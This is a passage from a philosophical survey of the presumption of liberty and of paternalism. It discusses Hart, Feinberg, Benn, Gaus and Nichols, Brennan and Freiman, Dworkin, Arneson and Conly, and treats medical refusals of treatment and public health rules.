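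Hart's argument is weakest in its claim that the right to be free is equal. A lecturer at Pomona College objected that a society could have promises without equal freedom, because promises show only that people have *some* right to be free that a promise can modify. A serf might have Sundays to himself and promise one of them to a friend, though his lord commands him for the other six days. Both the friend's claim and the lord's would make sense. Hart might answer that the villagers at the well appeal to fairness, and that fairness assumes equality. But serfs could treat one another fairly while nobody expected the lord to share their restrictions. Harris (1972) raised a more general objection in *Hart on Natural Rights*. Hart meant his thesis to hold whatever moral views its reader has, but Harris thought it could be repaired only by adopting a particular moral position. Hart's argument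 makes it hard to claim rights over other people while denying that interference needs a justification, but it doesn't show that everyone has the same protection from interference.

### Feinberg's four kinds of reason for coercion

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg started from the presumption and asked what could defeat it. In *Harm to Others* (1984), the first of his four volumes on the limits of the criminal law, he held that a legislator who can either impose a duty or leave people free should leave them free, other things being equal. He used the term "liberty-limiting principles" for claims about which reasons for coercion can outweigh the presumption.

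| Principle | What counts as a reason for coercion | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Preventing harm to people other than the person coerced | Stopping a parent from starving a child |
| Offence | Preventing serious offence to other people | Removing an obscene billboard |
| Legal paternalism | Preventing harm to the person coerced | Force-feeding an adult who is fasting |
| Legal moralism | Preventing immoral conduct, even if it harms and offends nobody | Punishing a private sexual practice |

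Each principle makes one kind of reason relevant but not conclusive. In *The Interest in Liberty on the Scales* (1978), Feinberg wrote that hardly anyone would deny that preventing harm to others always counts in favour of coercion, even if a minor harm does not justify the burden that preventing it would place on society. He also noted that some activities, such as drinking and owning guns, are often harmless in individual cases but harmful in total. Permitting them increases the total harm, prohibiting them also stops the harmless cases, and licensing them has its own difficulties.

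Feinberg accepted the harm and offence principles and rejected the other two as grounds for criminal law, though he allowed interference with choices that were not voluntary enough. He accepted the offence principle with some reluctance. In *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, a chapter of *Social Philosophy* (1973), his deciding example is a rich man who hires a billboard in Times Square to advertise sexual techniques. The billboard probably injures nobody, yet Feinberg thought that even the most dedicated liberal would find it hard to defend. Because prejudice can make people disgusted by innocent conduct, he required at least that any prohibited conduct be likely to offend almost everybody. This requirement gives a very small minority little protection, because a town with six fasters and six thousand people who find fasting disgusting comes close to meeting it. The fasters are better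 protected by the principle's limited scope, since Feinberg did not extend it to private conduct.

Lord Devlin defended one of two versions of legal moralism. He held that shared moral convictions bind a society together, so the law may suppress vice for the same reason that it suppresses subversion. Feinberg thought this was really an argument about harm to society. He endorsed much of Hart's reply, that a society may need some shared morality without needing its current one, and he also objected to the comparison with subversion. Subversion means changing a government by illegitimate methods, and everyone knows what the legitimate ones are, but morality has no constitution or legislature to define such methods. If there are legitimate ways to change morality, they are argument and example, and a state that uses force to protect conventional morality departs from them as much as a rebel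 would.

The purer version of moralism holds that wrongdoing makes the world worse even when it has no victim, and that punishing it makes the world better. Feinberg replied that to deter private acts the police would have to watch people in private, and would achieve only outward conformity. His reply is persuasive, but it depends on how one weighs these drawbacks against the good of punishing wrongdoing. A moralist can accept the presumption of liberty, which requires him to justify every prohibition, and offer the immorality of the conduct as his justification.

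Cruelty to animals is a harder case for Feinberg's position. He imagined a man who buys a five-hundred-acre ranch and spends every evening there torturing his own animals to death, where nobody can see or hear. Feinberg wanted the law to stop him without accepting legal moralism, so he proposed extending the harm principle to animals, but only to protect their interest in freedom from cruel or wanton pain.

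### The man splitting pebbles

Stanley Benn, a political philosopher in Australia, gave the presumption its best-known example in *A Theory of Freedom* (1988). Alan is splitting pebbles on a beach when Betty asks him to justify what he is doing. Unless she can point to something objectionable in it, Alan may ignore her. If Betty then handcuffs him or takes away every pebble within his reach, he can demand a justification from her. She cannot refuse on the ground that he never gave her one, because splitting pebbles did not stop her from doing as she liked. Benn concluded that the burden of justification falls on the person who interferes.

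The American philosopher Gerald Gaus drew from this case the general principle that people have no standing duty to justify their actions to others, and that interfering with someone without justification is wrong. Alan therefore has both a privilege to act and a claim against unjustified interference. Gaus and Nichols (2017), in *Moral Learning in the Open Society*, call a weaker form the Minimal Principle of Natural Liberty, under which Alan has a "blameless liberty" to act. They add that some important liberties, such as freedom of speech, also come with a claim right.

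Benn's example supports the privilege better than it supports the claim. If another visitor had gathered all the pebbles before Alan arrived, Alan would have been just as unable to split any, but she, like the man who reaches a shell first, would have done no wrong. Whether Betty wrongs Alan seems to depend on how she stops him. Handcuffing him is wrong on almost any theory, because it physically restrains him. Taking the pebbles is a better test of the claim, and it is less obvious that this wrongs him, unless she does it *in order to* stop him.

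Gaus needed the principle for a theory of law. On his view, a form of public reason liberalism, a coercive law must be justified to everyone who has to live under it, even though their values may differ. If a law fails this test, people remain free. Suppose nine of ten villagers have sufficient reason to accept a curfew and the tenth does not. A default of liberty rules out the curfew, whereas a default of obedience to the majority would impose it, even though the villagers' reasons are the same in both cases. David Wong applies a related demand for justification to people who do not share a morality.

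### Experiments on what no rule forbids

Gaus and Nichols also asked what people infer about cases that no rule covers. People may assume that whatever no rule prohibits is permitted, which Gaus and Nichols call natural liberty, or that whatever no rule permits is prohibited, which they call residual prohibition. They ran experiments with 114, 49, 188 and 93 adults recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online market for small paid tasks. Participants learned only prohibitions, only permissions, or both, and then judged a case that the rules did not mention. One scenario concerned which barns squeaky mice could enter.

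The predictions came from research on how people learn from teachers. A learner who assumes a teacher picks helpful examples will also draw conclusions from what the teacher leaves out. If the teacher lists the forbidden barns, any barn missing from the list is probably open to mice. Several participants explained their answers this way. One assumed that if the Green Barn were off limits, "there would be a rule specifying that."

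In the experiments with 114 and 49 participants, people who had learned prohibitions inferred liberty more often than chance. People who had learned permissions did not differ significantly from chance, so these two experiments give little support to the prediction that permissions lead people to infer residual prohibition. The result was clearer in the experiment with 93 participants, where the permission and prohibition groups differed greatly (t = 10.2, where a larger t means a bigger gap relative to the scatter in the answers). People who had learned both kinds of rule leaned towards liberty, differing greatly from the permission group (t = 6.98) and only slightly from the prohibition group (t = 2.05).

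In *Unspoken Rules*, Nichols and Gaus (2018) reported the same pattern across several experiments, again with a bias towards liberty after mixed training. They also found that people were less inclined to infer liberty when an act might cause harm. A defender of Mill would expect this, since Mill never asked people to presume that a dangerous act was permissible.

The experiments leave two gaps in the case for the presumption. First, people readily learned either default, depending on how the teacher worded the rules, so their answers cannot show which default is correct. Gaus and Nichols accepted that both can be learned and defended natural liberty on practical grounds. An open society constantly produces situations that no rule-maker foresaw, and people who may act without waiting for permission can explore them. Meany makes a similar point, that officials in a society based on permissions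 ask for evidence that could come only from trying the forbidden act. The second gap is that participants judged whether an act was allowed, which is a matter of privilege. A mouse may be free to enter the Green Barn without having a claim that the farmer leave the door open.

### Whether any lone consideration would win

In 2016 the American philosopher Jason Brennan defended a presumption of liberty. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *Quotation of the Day* (DBx 2021), he wrote that "day-to-day morality is libertarian" and that people presume restrictions on liberty to be wrong until someone shows otherwise. He called this the best way for a moral pluralist to defend liberty. Eight years later he became one of the main critics of the argument from the beach.

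Brennan and Freiman (2024), in *How not to argue for the presumption of liberty*, argue that Benn's case shows at best the trivial point that when a story specifies that only one moral concern is relevant, there is a presumption in favour of that concern. It is easy to build a rival to the pebble case. Alan lies on the beach with a painful sting, and Betty has ointment that would cure it. She is not busy, the ointment is worth nothing to her and nobody else needs it. If she walks past without helping, Alan can fairly ask why. By Benn's method, this would establish a presumption in favour of relieving pain.

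A follower of Ross can accept all this without much loss. Every prima facie duty wins when nothing opposes it, and the pebble case may still show that non-interference is one of these duties. Since Alan could lose his pebbles without being hurt, it may even be the kind of case a critic would need to add the duty to Ross's list. But the case cannot show that liberty has a special place among several considerations. Suppose a council wants to tax the comfortable to treat the sick. The taxpayers can cite the presumption against compelling them, and the patients can cite the presumption against leaving them in pain, so each side can claim that the other bears the burden of justification.

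Defenders of Benn can reply that the beach example involves more than one person's liberty. Betty also wants to use her handcuffs, and neither person has offered a reason, yet people ask only Betty for a justification. The example therefore depends on a difference between using one's own freedom and taking away someone else's, which the sting case lacks. This reply seems right, but it explains why interference is a moral concern without showing that other concerns don't carry their own burdens of justification.

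Brennan and Freiman also deny that the experiments by Gaus and Nichols show that intuitions about liberty are fairly uniform or universal. The results partly support them, because participants who had learned permissions did not share the supposed default. Brennan and Freiman conclude that without the presumption, public reason liberalism is in serious jeopardy.

The damage it does depends on what else could support the demand for public justification. Bláhová (2026), in *Reactive Attitudes, Moral Autonomy, and Rationalized Evil*, discusses Anthony Taylor and Collis Tahzib, who read Gaus as basing that demand on reactive attitudes, such as the resentment people feel towards those who wrong them. They argue that, on this reading, his test of sufficient reasons becomes either replaceable or counterintuitive. Bláhová offers a more charitable reconstruction, in which these attitudes play a descriptive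 role in the theory. If some such account succeeds, Gaus's demand for justification might survive without the beach example, but he would still need the presumption to explain why people are free to act when a justification fails.

### Can logic settle the burden?

A different defence tries to do without moral premises. *Liberty, Presumption of* calls the presumption "a pure product of logic and epistemology" and says that it does not depend on anyone's love of freedom. It argues that the possible reasons against an act are endless, so a man who had to show that his act was permissible could refute a hundred of them and his opponents could always think of another. An opponent needs only one good reason, and can present evidence for it. The burden of proof must therefore fall on the opponent, because only he can meet it. The presumption of innocence has the same basis on this account, because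 the prosecution can prove that someone committed a crime, but the accused cannot rule out every accusation. Meany likewise holds that nobody can show in advance that a choice will create no risk, offend no conviction and disrupt no business.

But interfering is also an act. When Betty reaches for the handcuffs, she cannot refute every possible reason against using them either, so the logical argument puts the burden on Alan. He can meet it by saying that she is taking away his freedom, but that is a good reason only if freedom matters morally. The argument favors whoever is about to act, whether that is the person fasting or the policeman. Distinguishing between them requires a moral premise, and Meany elsewhere supplies the premise that people are moral equals and nobody is naturally entitled to rule another.

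Many egalitarians hold a similar presumption about equality, treating an equal division of goods as just unless someone can justify a departure from it. Stark (2017), in *The Presumption of Equality*, finds the existing arguments for this default unsound, though she thinks Rawls defended it indirectly. Gaus and Nichols discuss a related worry from the political philosopher Rainer Forst: if a person's liberty needs no justification while claims of equality and justice do, morality favours liberty before the argument has begun. Gaus and Nichols find the alternative unattractive, since nobody could do anything without prior moral approval. They also argue that a set of moral rules needs some way of dealing with gaps, because a person who wants to obey the rules cannot tell what they allow if they neither permit nor forbid an act.

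There is a good reason to have a default for what people may do, but it is less clear that the same default should govern what others may do to them. Liberty Fund's *Finding Fault with the Default Theory*, a reply to the philosopher Nicholas Capaldi, points out that Hobbes, who valued peace above everything else, made obedience to the law the default and left people free only where the law set no rule. The reply adds that people who disagree about what liberty is will also disagree about who is curtailing it. A landowner who fences a common says that trespassers interfere with him, while the villagers say that the fence interferes with them. A rule that requires whoever interferes to justify it cannot settle their dispute, because they disagree about who is interfering.

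### Whether only some liberties deserve it

Other critics object that the presumption covers too much. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin denied that people have any general right to liberty. If New York makes Lexington Avenue one-way, it reduces drivers' freedom, but no driver can complain that the city has violated his rights. Dworkin thought that a genuine right must hold even when overriding it would serve the general welfare somewhat better. In his view, people have rights only to particular liberties, such as freedom of speech.

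This is a strong argument against giving every liberty great weight, but not against a bare presumption of liberty. The city needed a reason to change the traffic rules, and it had one. If officials had closed the avenue for no reason, drivers could have objected. In *Justice as Fairness* (2001), Rawls accepted a general presumption against restricting conduct without sufficient reason, but gave special priority only to a list of basic liberties, such as liberty of conscience.

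Drawing up that list is difficult. Rawls tied the basic liberties to two moral powers, the capacity for a sense of justice and the capacity to form and pursue a view of what is good in life. According to *What Are Basic Liberties*, his requirement that a basic liberty be *necessary* for these powers wrongly excludes some forms of freedom of movement. Replacing necessity with probability includes them but excludes other freedoms that Rawls rightly counted as basic, so the article relies on a further principle about when the use of political power is legitimate. The list also distinguishes between people who do the same thing for different reasons. A woman who lives on water for two weeks as an act of worship exercises liberty of conscience, but a man who does so to fit into a suit probably does not.

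In *The Presumption of Freedom* (1983), the American legal philosopher Douglas Husak questioned whether freedom in general has any privileged status. His later book *Overcriminalization* (2008) argues that punishing people is harder to justify than preventing them from acting, even when the liberty at stake is the same. Suppose a state wants to ban doughnuts to protect public health. The liberty to eat doughnuts is a small one, and a modest reason might be enough to restrict it. But people also have a right not to be punished, and imprisoning someone for eating a doughnut requires a far better reason.

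Libertarians resist any ranking of liberties. *Liberty, Presumption of* likens the complaint that the presumption protects trivial freedoms to blaming an umbrella for keeping the rain off ordinary people as well as the great and the good. It warns, as Meany does, that a ranking would give someone the power to decide whose freedoms matter. Meany would protect the sale of fidget spinners as readily as the writing of a scholarly book. But his rule that severe interference needs a stronger justification requires somebody to judge severity, and that seems hard to do without asking what the person loses.

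*The Interest in Liberty on the Scales* offers one way to judge this without deciding which pursuits are noble. Feinberg compared options by how "fecund" they are, meaning roughly how many further options they open. Taking someone's car in an emergency closes a few of the owner's options for an afternoon, while kidnapping the owner closes nearly all of them. By this measure, confining the man with the suit to a hospital ward is as serious as confining the worshipper. The measure leaves out the difference the fast makes to each of them, since missing two weeks of worship may matter far more to her than the number of options it closes.

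## Interference for a person's own good, 1972 to the present

Confining either of them to a ward for their own health would be paternalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines a paternalistic act as one that interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, without that person's consent, only because the person interfering believes it will do them good. Mill's principle rules out paternalism, yet he approved of two measures that look paternalistic, and later philosophers have used both to argue for more.

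### The unsafe bridge and the slavery contract

Suppose a man is about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill thought that anyone who saw him could seize him and turn him back "without any real infringement of his liberty", because liberty consists in doing what one desires and the man does not desire to fall into the river. On this account, stopping him does not override his claim to be left alone, because that claim protects his choices and he has not chosen to fall.

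On its own, the argument would permit far too much interference, since smokers do not want cancer and climbers do not want to fall. Mill confined it to cases where disaster is certain. If crossing is merely dangerous, he thought, only the person himself can judge whether his reason is worth the risk, so others should warn him and then let him go. He made exceptions for children, the delirious, and anyone too excited or absorbed to reflect.

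Mill also approved of the law's refusal to enforce a contract by which a man sells himself into slavery, writing that freedom cannot require that he "should be free not to be free". A slave's continued service does not show that slavery suits him, because he cannot leave, as with other lifelong commitments. By selling himself, the man also gives up the liberty that was the reason for letting him decide.

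This is a mild measure, since the man may still serve his master for as long as he likes. He loses the price he could have sold himself for, because nobody will pay much for a slave who can leave the next morning. Mill thought the same reasons applied to many other contracts, and that people should be able to withdraw from almost any engagement that does not concern money. But he added that someone who has encouraged another person to build a life around them, as a husband or wife does, takes on obligations that "may possibly be overruled, but cannot be ignored".

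### Dworkin's appeal to consent

The American philosopher Gerald Dworkin (not Ronald Dworkin, who denied a general right to liberty) found a mistake in Mill's argument against letting a man sell himself into slavery. In *Paternalism* (1972), he objected that a slave's later service may be no evidence that slavery suits him, but the law blocks the sale itself, which the man chooses freely. The man might be right that the sale serves his interests, for instance if the price would pay for his daughter's operation. Dworkin thought the real reason for refusing to enforce the contract was to preserve the man's ability to make future choices. This narrow principle permits paternalism only if it leaves the person with more freedom than he would otherwise have had.

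Dworkin then concluded that only some form of consent could justify a wider range of paternalistic laws, such as those requiring motorcyclists to wear helmets. Parents restrict their children expecting that the children will eventually see why. Some philosophers had extended this idea to adults by arguing that a person compelled to act rationally is only following his real will, so nobody has interfered with him. Dworkin saw no gain in disguising interference in this way.

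Sometimes people actually consent to interference in advance. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus orders his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore any later order to release him, because he knows the Sirens' song will change his mind. His order cancels their duty to let him go, even when he begs them to. Few motorists, however, have asked the state to make them wear seat belts. Dworkin answered that we all know we are sometimes ignorant, weak-willed or irrational, so it would be prudent to take out "social insurance policies" by letting elected representatives protect us from ourselves within limits. One can then test a proposed law by asking whether fully rational people would accept it as a form of protection.

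Dworkin thought rational people would accept protection against decisions that are dangerous, far-reaching and hard to reverse, such as taking a drug that destroys the capacity to choose. He thought they would reject a complete ban on suicide but might accept a compulsory waiting period, because people often decide to kill themselves while too frightened or depressed to think clearly. He imagined a Suicide Board, made up of a psychologist and a member chosen by the applicant, which would have to talk to the applicant, though he would not need its approval.

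The case for banning cigarettes depends on why a person smokes. A smoker who does not know that cigarettes shorten life needs information. If he knows this and wants to stop but lacks the willpower, a ban would help him do what he already wants. Another smoker may know the figures but give them too little weight because the danger is decades away. A ban would impose something on him, and Dworkin thought its supporters would have to argue that he would give up smoking if he weighed the danger accurately.

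Dworkin also compared what different laws take away. Having to wear a seat belt does not spoil a drive, but a ban on mountaineering could deprive a climber of something central to her identity. He proposed two safeguards. The authorities must produce strong evidence of the harm they mean to prevent, on the principle "better two men ruin themselves than one man be unjustly deprived of liberty". If they could prevent it without restricting liberty, they must do so, even at great expense.

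The appeal to imagined consent is weaker than the story of Odysseus makes it look. A motorist who has always hated seat belts has not waived her claim against interference, even if a more rational version of her would have. That rational people would want the law is a good reason to think it benefits her, and the benefit may outweigh her claim, but it does not remove the claim. Dworkin warned that a dispute about what rational people would accept can be a disguised dispute about values. A Christian Scientist who refuses a blood transfusion may care more about keeping impure substances out of his body than about staying alive, and it is hard to show that this ranking is irrational without rejecting his religion.

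### Feinberg's test of voluntariness

Joel Feinberg, who had listed preventing harm to oneself among his four possible reasons for coercion, tried to avoid judging people's values. In *Harm to Self* (1986), he asked how voluntary a dangerous choice was, not how wise it was. In *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Arneson lists what makes a choice less than fully voluntary on this view. The choice may be forced by someone else, depend on a factual mistake or bad reasoning, or be made in an emotional state unsuited to clear thought or without careful consideration.

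Few choices pass such a test perfectly, so Feinberg required only that a choice be voluntary *enough*. The standard rises with the size of the possible harm and how hard it would be to undo. An impulsive choice is voluntary enough if it is to order a third slice of cake, but not if it is to drink bleach.

Soft paternalism permits interference only when a choice falls short of this standard, or until someone finds out whether it does. Hard paternalism also permits interference with choices that meet it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a version of Mill's bridge in which the man speaks only Japanese and nobody there can warn him. Both views allow a bystander to hold him back until someone finds out whether he knows the bridge is dangerous. If he knows and means to kill himself, a soft paternalist must let him cross, but a hard paternalist may sometimes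 stop him.

Feinberg accepted soft paternalism and rejected hard paternalism, at least as a basis for criminal law. He thought that a life belongs to the person living it, "and to no one else", so that person must decide what to risk, including their own future. Arneson notes that this view protects young people who take up smoking because they like how it looks, even if they know that most older smokers regret having started. Their choice is voluntary because of how they make it, whether or not they later regret it. Dworkin gave more weight to a person's later agreement with the interference, which he saw as central to justifying restrictions on children.

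### The informed faster and the mistaken one

The woman in version A knows that her fast may kill her. Since death cannot be undone, Feinberg's test sets a high standard for her choice. The neighbour is allowed to find out whether the elders have threatened her, how long she has thought about the fast, and whether she began it in a fit of despair. If her choice meets the standard, soft paternalism gives the neighbour no reason to stop her. The neighbour may also owe her an apology if finding out meant interrupting her prayers, because she had a claim against interruption all along.

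Her choice may become less voluntary as the fast goes on, since starvation can cloud judgement. By the fourth week, she may no longer understand what people say to her. What the neighbour may do then depends on what she said while she could still think clearly. If she asked to be fed once she became confused, her request works like Odysseus's order and the neighbour may feed her. If she asked everyone to let the fast run its course, then on Feinberg's view her earlier decision has authority over her later condition. If she said nothing, the neighbour may feed her at least until she can decide again.

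In version B, the man thinks that weeks without food do no lasting harm. This serious factual mistake makes his choice substantially nonvoluntary, as it would if he sprinkled white poison on his dinner thinking it was salt. The neighbour may therefore stop him for long enough to correct the mistake, without overriding any claim of his.

If he refuses to believe her, he is still mistaken, but under Feinberg's test a mistake counts only if it is material, meaning that it makes a difference to the decision. The neighbour can ask what he would do if the doctors turned out to be right. If he says he would stop at once, his fast depends on the mistake, and she may go on restraining him. If he says he would fast anyway because God asks it of him, his false belief is not what keeps him fasting, and his case is much closer to the woman's. His answer is imperfect evidence, since people cannot always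 predict what they would do, but it is better than the neighbour's guess.

### Arneson's case for hard paternalism

In *Mill versus Paternalism* (1980), Richard Arneson defended an almost complete rejection of paternalism. He later judged that attempt inconsistent and unsuccessful, and used Feinberg's work to argue for the opposite view.

Arneson points out that infringements of the same right can differ greatly in seriousness. A right against theft covers a person's house and also his spare shirt button, so infringing it may take nearly everything he has or almost nothing. Likewise, a theocracy that dictates every important decision infringes the right against paternalism far more seriously than a seat belt law does. If the interference is slight and the person stands to lose a great deal without it, Arneson thinks it would be fanaticism to respect the right regardless.

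Feinberg had moved in this direction, as Pope (2002) recounts in *A Definition and Defense of Hard Paternalism*. In 1986, Feinberg called personal autonomy a "moral trump card" and wrote that no interference with it was trivial. Two years later, in the last volume of his series, he admitted that giving a person's own good no weight at all was too extreme to be plausible. He gave it "very slight weight" and called this a trivial concession. Pope thinks the concession was important, and he seems right. Once a person's good has some weight, a slight interference that prevents a great harm may be justified, so the duty not to interfere for someone's own good is a very stringent prima facie duty rather than an absolute one.

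Arneson's second argument is that Feinberg relies too heavily on voluntariness. Countries have a right to govern themselves, even foolishly. If Mexico bases its economic policy on a false theory, the United States may not send troops to correct it. Arneson asks why a person's sovereignty over himself should be different. A man who races his car on a foggy road has not deliberated, but he may like being the kind of man who doesn't, and he will resent interference as much as anyone. If Feinberg would stop this man for his own good, it is hard to explain why he would let another ruin himself just as pointlessly after careful thought.

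Arneson also describes a law that requires people who walk in the woods during the hunting season to wear bright red. Feinberg defended such laws without appealing to hard paternalism. He argued that some walkers would not have thought about the danger, that the injured might need hospital care at public expense, and that hunters suffer when they shoot someone by accident. Arneson imagines a case in which none of these reasons applies, because every walker knows the danger and enjoys it, all of them carry insurance, and the hunters feel no guilt. He still thinks the law is sensible, because it saves the walkers' lives and only requires them to wear a red jacket. Many readers will agree, but partly because the jacket matters so little to anyone, so the example does not show that the state may keep the walkers out of the woods.

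His most original argument concerns fairness. Some people make better decisions than others, mostly because of genes and upbringing they did not choose. A perfectly prudent person would hardly ever gain from a paternalistic law, while a poor decision-maker might gain a great deal. Poor decision-makers also tend to have worse lives, so if justice gives priority to the worse off, it favours sensible paternalism. Arneson calls the opposing view "an ideology of the good choosers". The argument is strongest for a habit like taking methamphetamine, which gives users brief pleasure followed by long misery. It is more dangerous when applied to the fasters, because people outside a religion readily assume its members are bad choosers. A law meant to help the worse off could then suppress a practice whose value the lawmakers do not see.

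Arneson's hardest case for Feinberg is a young man who wants to kill himself over a disappointment, perhaps because someone else adopted the rabbit he had hoped to take home. He is neither ill nor confused, and he knows he would get over it but does not want to. On Feinberg's view, he has a right to kill himself. Arneson replies that a person is more like a trustee of his life than its owner, and has a duty not to waste it. He would apply this duty even to Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island with nobody else to benefit. The duty weakens as life has less to offer, so a dying patient who chooses death to escape severe pain does not violate it.

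A duty of this kind does not by itself allow anyone to enforce it, since people can have a claim against interference even when they act wrongly. Arneson accepts something like this, since he thinks coercion would be wrong when a person falls only a little short of the duty but might be justified when the failure is gross. The woman in version A does not obviously fail in the duty. She is risking her life for what she regards as the most important thing in it, so Arneson's argument supports stopping her only if he can show that her worship is not worth the risk.

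### Conly's case for coercion

In *Against Autonomy* (2013), Conly goes further and recommends making some harmful choices illegal. Her proposals include a ban on cigarettes, smaller restaurant portions, compulsory saving and limits on personal debt. She starts from evidence in psychology and behavioural economics that people regularly reason badly about how to reach their own goals. She argues that respect for autonomy rests on a flattering picture of people as rational agents, which this evidence does not support.

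Conly's opening example resembles Mill's example of the unsafe bridge. A man is about to drink antifreeze that he takes for a sports drink. Conly would grab his arm, even if she had told him what it was and he refused to believe her. She thinks many other situations are essentially the same. Smokers have heard the warnings, yet about a fifth of American adults smoked when she wrote, and most of them probably wished they didn't. In her view, education had not stopped them because they only "sort of know" the danger and don't imagine it vividly enough to act on it.

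She therefore doubts that anyone can draw Feinberg's line. People's choices can be more or less informed and more or less voluntary, with no natural cutoff. She would judge a law only by whether its benefits to people outweigh its drawbacks, including their resentment. She also criticizes the "nudges" that Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler recommend, such as putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria or enrolling employees in a pension scheme unless they opt out. In her view, nudges manipulate people and so fail to respect their reasoning, while still leaving them free to make harmful choices such as smoking.

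Conly's argument gives less reason to stop the fasters than it seems to. She wants to help people reach their own ultimate goals, and she justifies coercion on the grounds that they make mistakes about how to reach them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this weak paternalism, whereas strong paternalism also corrects people's goals. If the man in version B wants a long life, he may be mistaken about how to get one. The woman in version A wants to worship in a particular way, and in her religion that means fasting. Conly could justify stopping her only by showing that other goals matter more to her.

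Reviewing Sarah Conly's *Against Autonomy* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Gerald Dworkin questioned the use of punishment to protect people from themselves. The state may punish a reckless driver because he endangered other people. If it punishes a motorcyclist for riding without a helmet, it uses him to deter others when he has only been imprudent, and imprudence does not deserve condemnation. Conly would rather prosecute cigarette companies than smokers. Dworkin replied that a manufacturer would then go to prison for selling adults something they want, because they are considered poor decision-makers. He suggested that taxes, permits and cars that will not start until the driver fastens the belt avoid most of this problem.

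He also objected that Conly treats liberty as one good among others, to be traded for whatever best satisfies a person's desires. Dworkin reads Mill as holding that choosing one's own way of life is part of what gives a human life its worth, so a longer life under constant supervision is not clearly better. A reviewer for the Future of Freedom Foundation, a libertarian organisation, made a cruder version of the point. The reviewer, who had smoked for 35 years and enjoyed every cigarette, complained that Conly's calculation left out many of the drawbacks of a ban. Losing that enjoyment would be a real loss, but it has to be weighed against the wishes of the many smokers who would rather never have started.

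### When a patient refuses treatment

In medicine, the person interfering is often a doctor who knows far more about the danger than the patient does. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out the field's most influential framework in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, first published in 1979. They recognise four principles, all prima facie in Ross's sense: respect for autonomy, non-maleficence, beneficence and justice. In hard paternalism, on this view, beneficence overrides respect for autonomy. Pope notes that Beauchamp and Childress think this is sometimes right, but defend it only for particular acts, not as a general policy.

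They allow a doctor to override a competent patient's choice only under these conditions:

1. The patient faces a significant harm that someone can prevent.
2. Overriding the choice will probably prevent it.
3. The expected benefits to the patient outweigh the risks to the patient.
4. There is no morally better way to prevent the harm.
5. The doctor restricts the patient's autonomy as little as possible.

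Suppose a patient, while competent, told the nurses not to raise the rails on his bed because they make him feel like a child. He is now heavily sedated and could easily fall and break a hip. The rails would prevent this and pose little risk to him, and nobody is free to sit beside him all night. Raising them only until the sedative wears off would meet all five conditions. The nurses should still explain themselves in the morning and apologise for ignoring his instructions.

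Suppose a Jehovah's Witness is bleeding heavily after an operation. She is competent, and has refused a blood transfusion because she believes God forbids it. She will probably die without blood and would probably recover with it. The surgeons have run out of other methods, so a single transfusion is the least restrictive way to save her. Judged by her physical health alone, a transfusion seems to meet the conditions as well as the bed rails do, and its benefit is much greater. Yet most medical ethicists think giving her the blood would be seriously wrong.

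One explanation is that benefit includes more than her health, because a transfusion may leave her alive but convinced that she has betrayed God. Beauchamp and Childress also discuss adding a condition that the act must not infringe a substantial interest in autonomy, with a Jehovah's Witness as their example. Pope, who wrote his dissertation under Beauchamp, includes a similar requirement among his seven conditions. He permits hard paternalism only if the patient has a low autonomy interest in the choice, or a high one that is irrational. He also demands strong evidence that his other conditions hold. The man with the bed rails has a low interest, but the Witness has a very high one, so Pope's account would permit overriding her refusal only if that interest is irrational. A doctor who thinks her religion is false might be tempted to say that it is.

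Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* offers a way to resist that temptation. It asks whether a patient's judgement is mistaken by the standards of her own evaluative outlook, including the outlook of her ideal self, or only by outside standards. A Jehovah's Witness who has misunderstood her church's teaching about a particular blood product may be wrong by her own standards. If she has understood it, a doctor who overrules her is imposing his.

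Medical practice has moved towards letting patients decide. In 1972, Dworkin listed compulsory blood transfusions for members of certain religious sects among the existing restrictions on liberty. In his review of Conly, he wrote that competent patients now have an absolute right to decide whether and how doctors treat them. He mentioned cancer patients who refuse chemotherapy to preserve their fertility, and people who would rather die than live without a limb. This right protects some decisions that leave patients worse off. Dworkin doubted that anyone who judges rules only by their consequences could justify it, though a utilitarian might reply that doctors allowed to make exceptions would make too many.

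In the mid-2000s, Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen built a computer program called MedEthEx to find out how these principles combine. It dealt with one type of dilemma, in which a competent patient refuses a recommended treatment and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. People scored each option from −2 (a serious violation) to +2 (the fullest possible satisfaction) on respect for autonomy, non-maleficence and beneficence. The researchers trained the program on four cases with answers supplied by ethicists, and it then gave the answers the ethicists thought correct in the other 14 of the 18 possible cases. The rule it learned was to challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would involve any violation of non-maleficence or a severe violation of beneficence. Most of the moral judgement lies in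 assigning the scores, which people still had to do, and the program's agreement with the ethicists does not show that they were right. The rule also covers only attempts to persuade the patient, not treatment by force.

### Public health and ordinary purchases

A doctor can ask a patient what she understands and cares about, but a health department makes rules for millions of people and cannot tell which of them have chosen voluntarily. Powers, Faden and Saghai (2012), in *Liberty, Mill, and the Framework of Public Health Ethics*, argue that public health rules should not all have to overcome the same presumption of liberty. They find three levels of protection in Mill. Some liberties, such as liberty of conscience, are immune from interference. Others have a presumption in their favour that harm to other people can outweigh. Many ordinary market transactions have no such presumption, and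 the state may regulate them whenever the public gains more than it loses.

Powers and colleagues explain the difference by the value of directing one's own life. Choosing a religion or an occupation shapes a person's life for decades, but most consumer decisions do not. If a city limits the salt in restaurant soup, diners lose almost none of what Mill wanted to protect. They would therefore take "the thumb off the liberty end of the scale" and compare the health benefits directly with the inconvenience.

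This is only partly convincing as an account of Mill. He did say that free trade rests on different grounds from individual liberty, and he applied this to rules against adulterated goods and dangerous workplaces. But he gave liberty some weight even in trade, and he thought that any measure meant to make a product impossible or difficult to obtain, such as a restriction on poisons, raises a question of liberty because it interferes with the *buyer*. In his view, shops could label a poison as dangerous without violating anyone's liberty, since no buyer can wish not to know what he has bought, and they could keep a register of who bought it and why. Requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase would go too far, because it would make the poison expensive and sometimes impossible to get for legitimate uses. Powers and colleagues count labels and registers among the rules that involve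 no presumption of liberty, but Mill approved of them because they hardly restrict the buyer.

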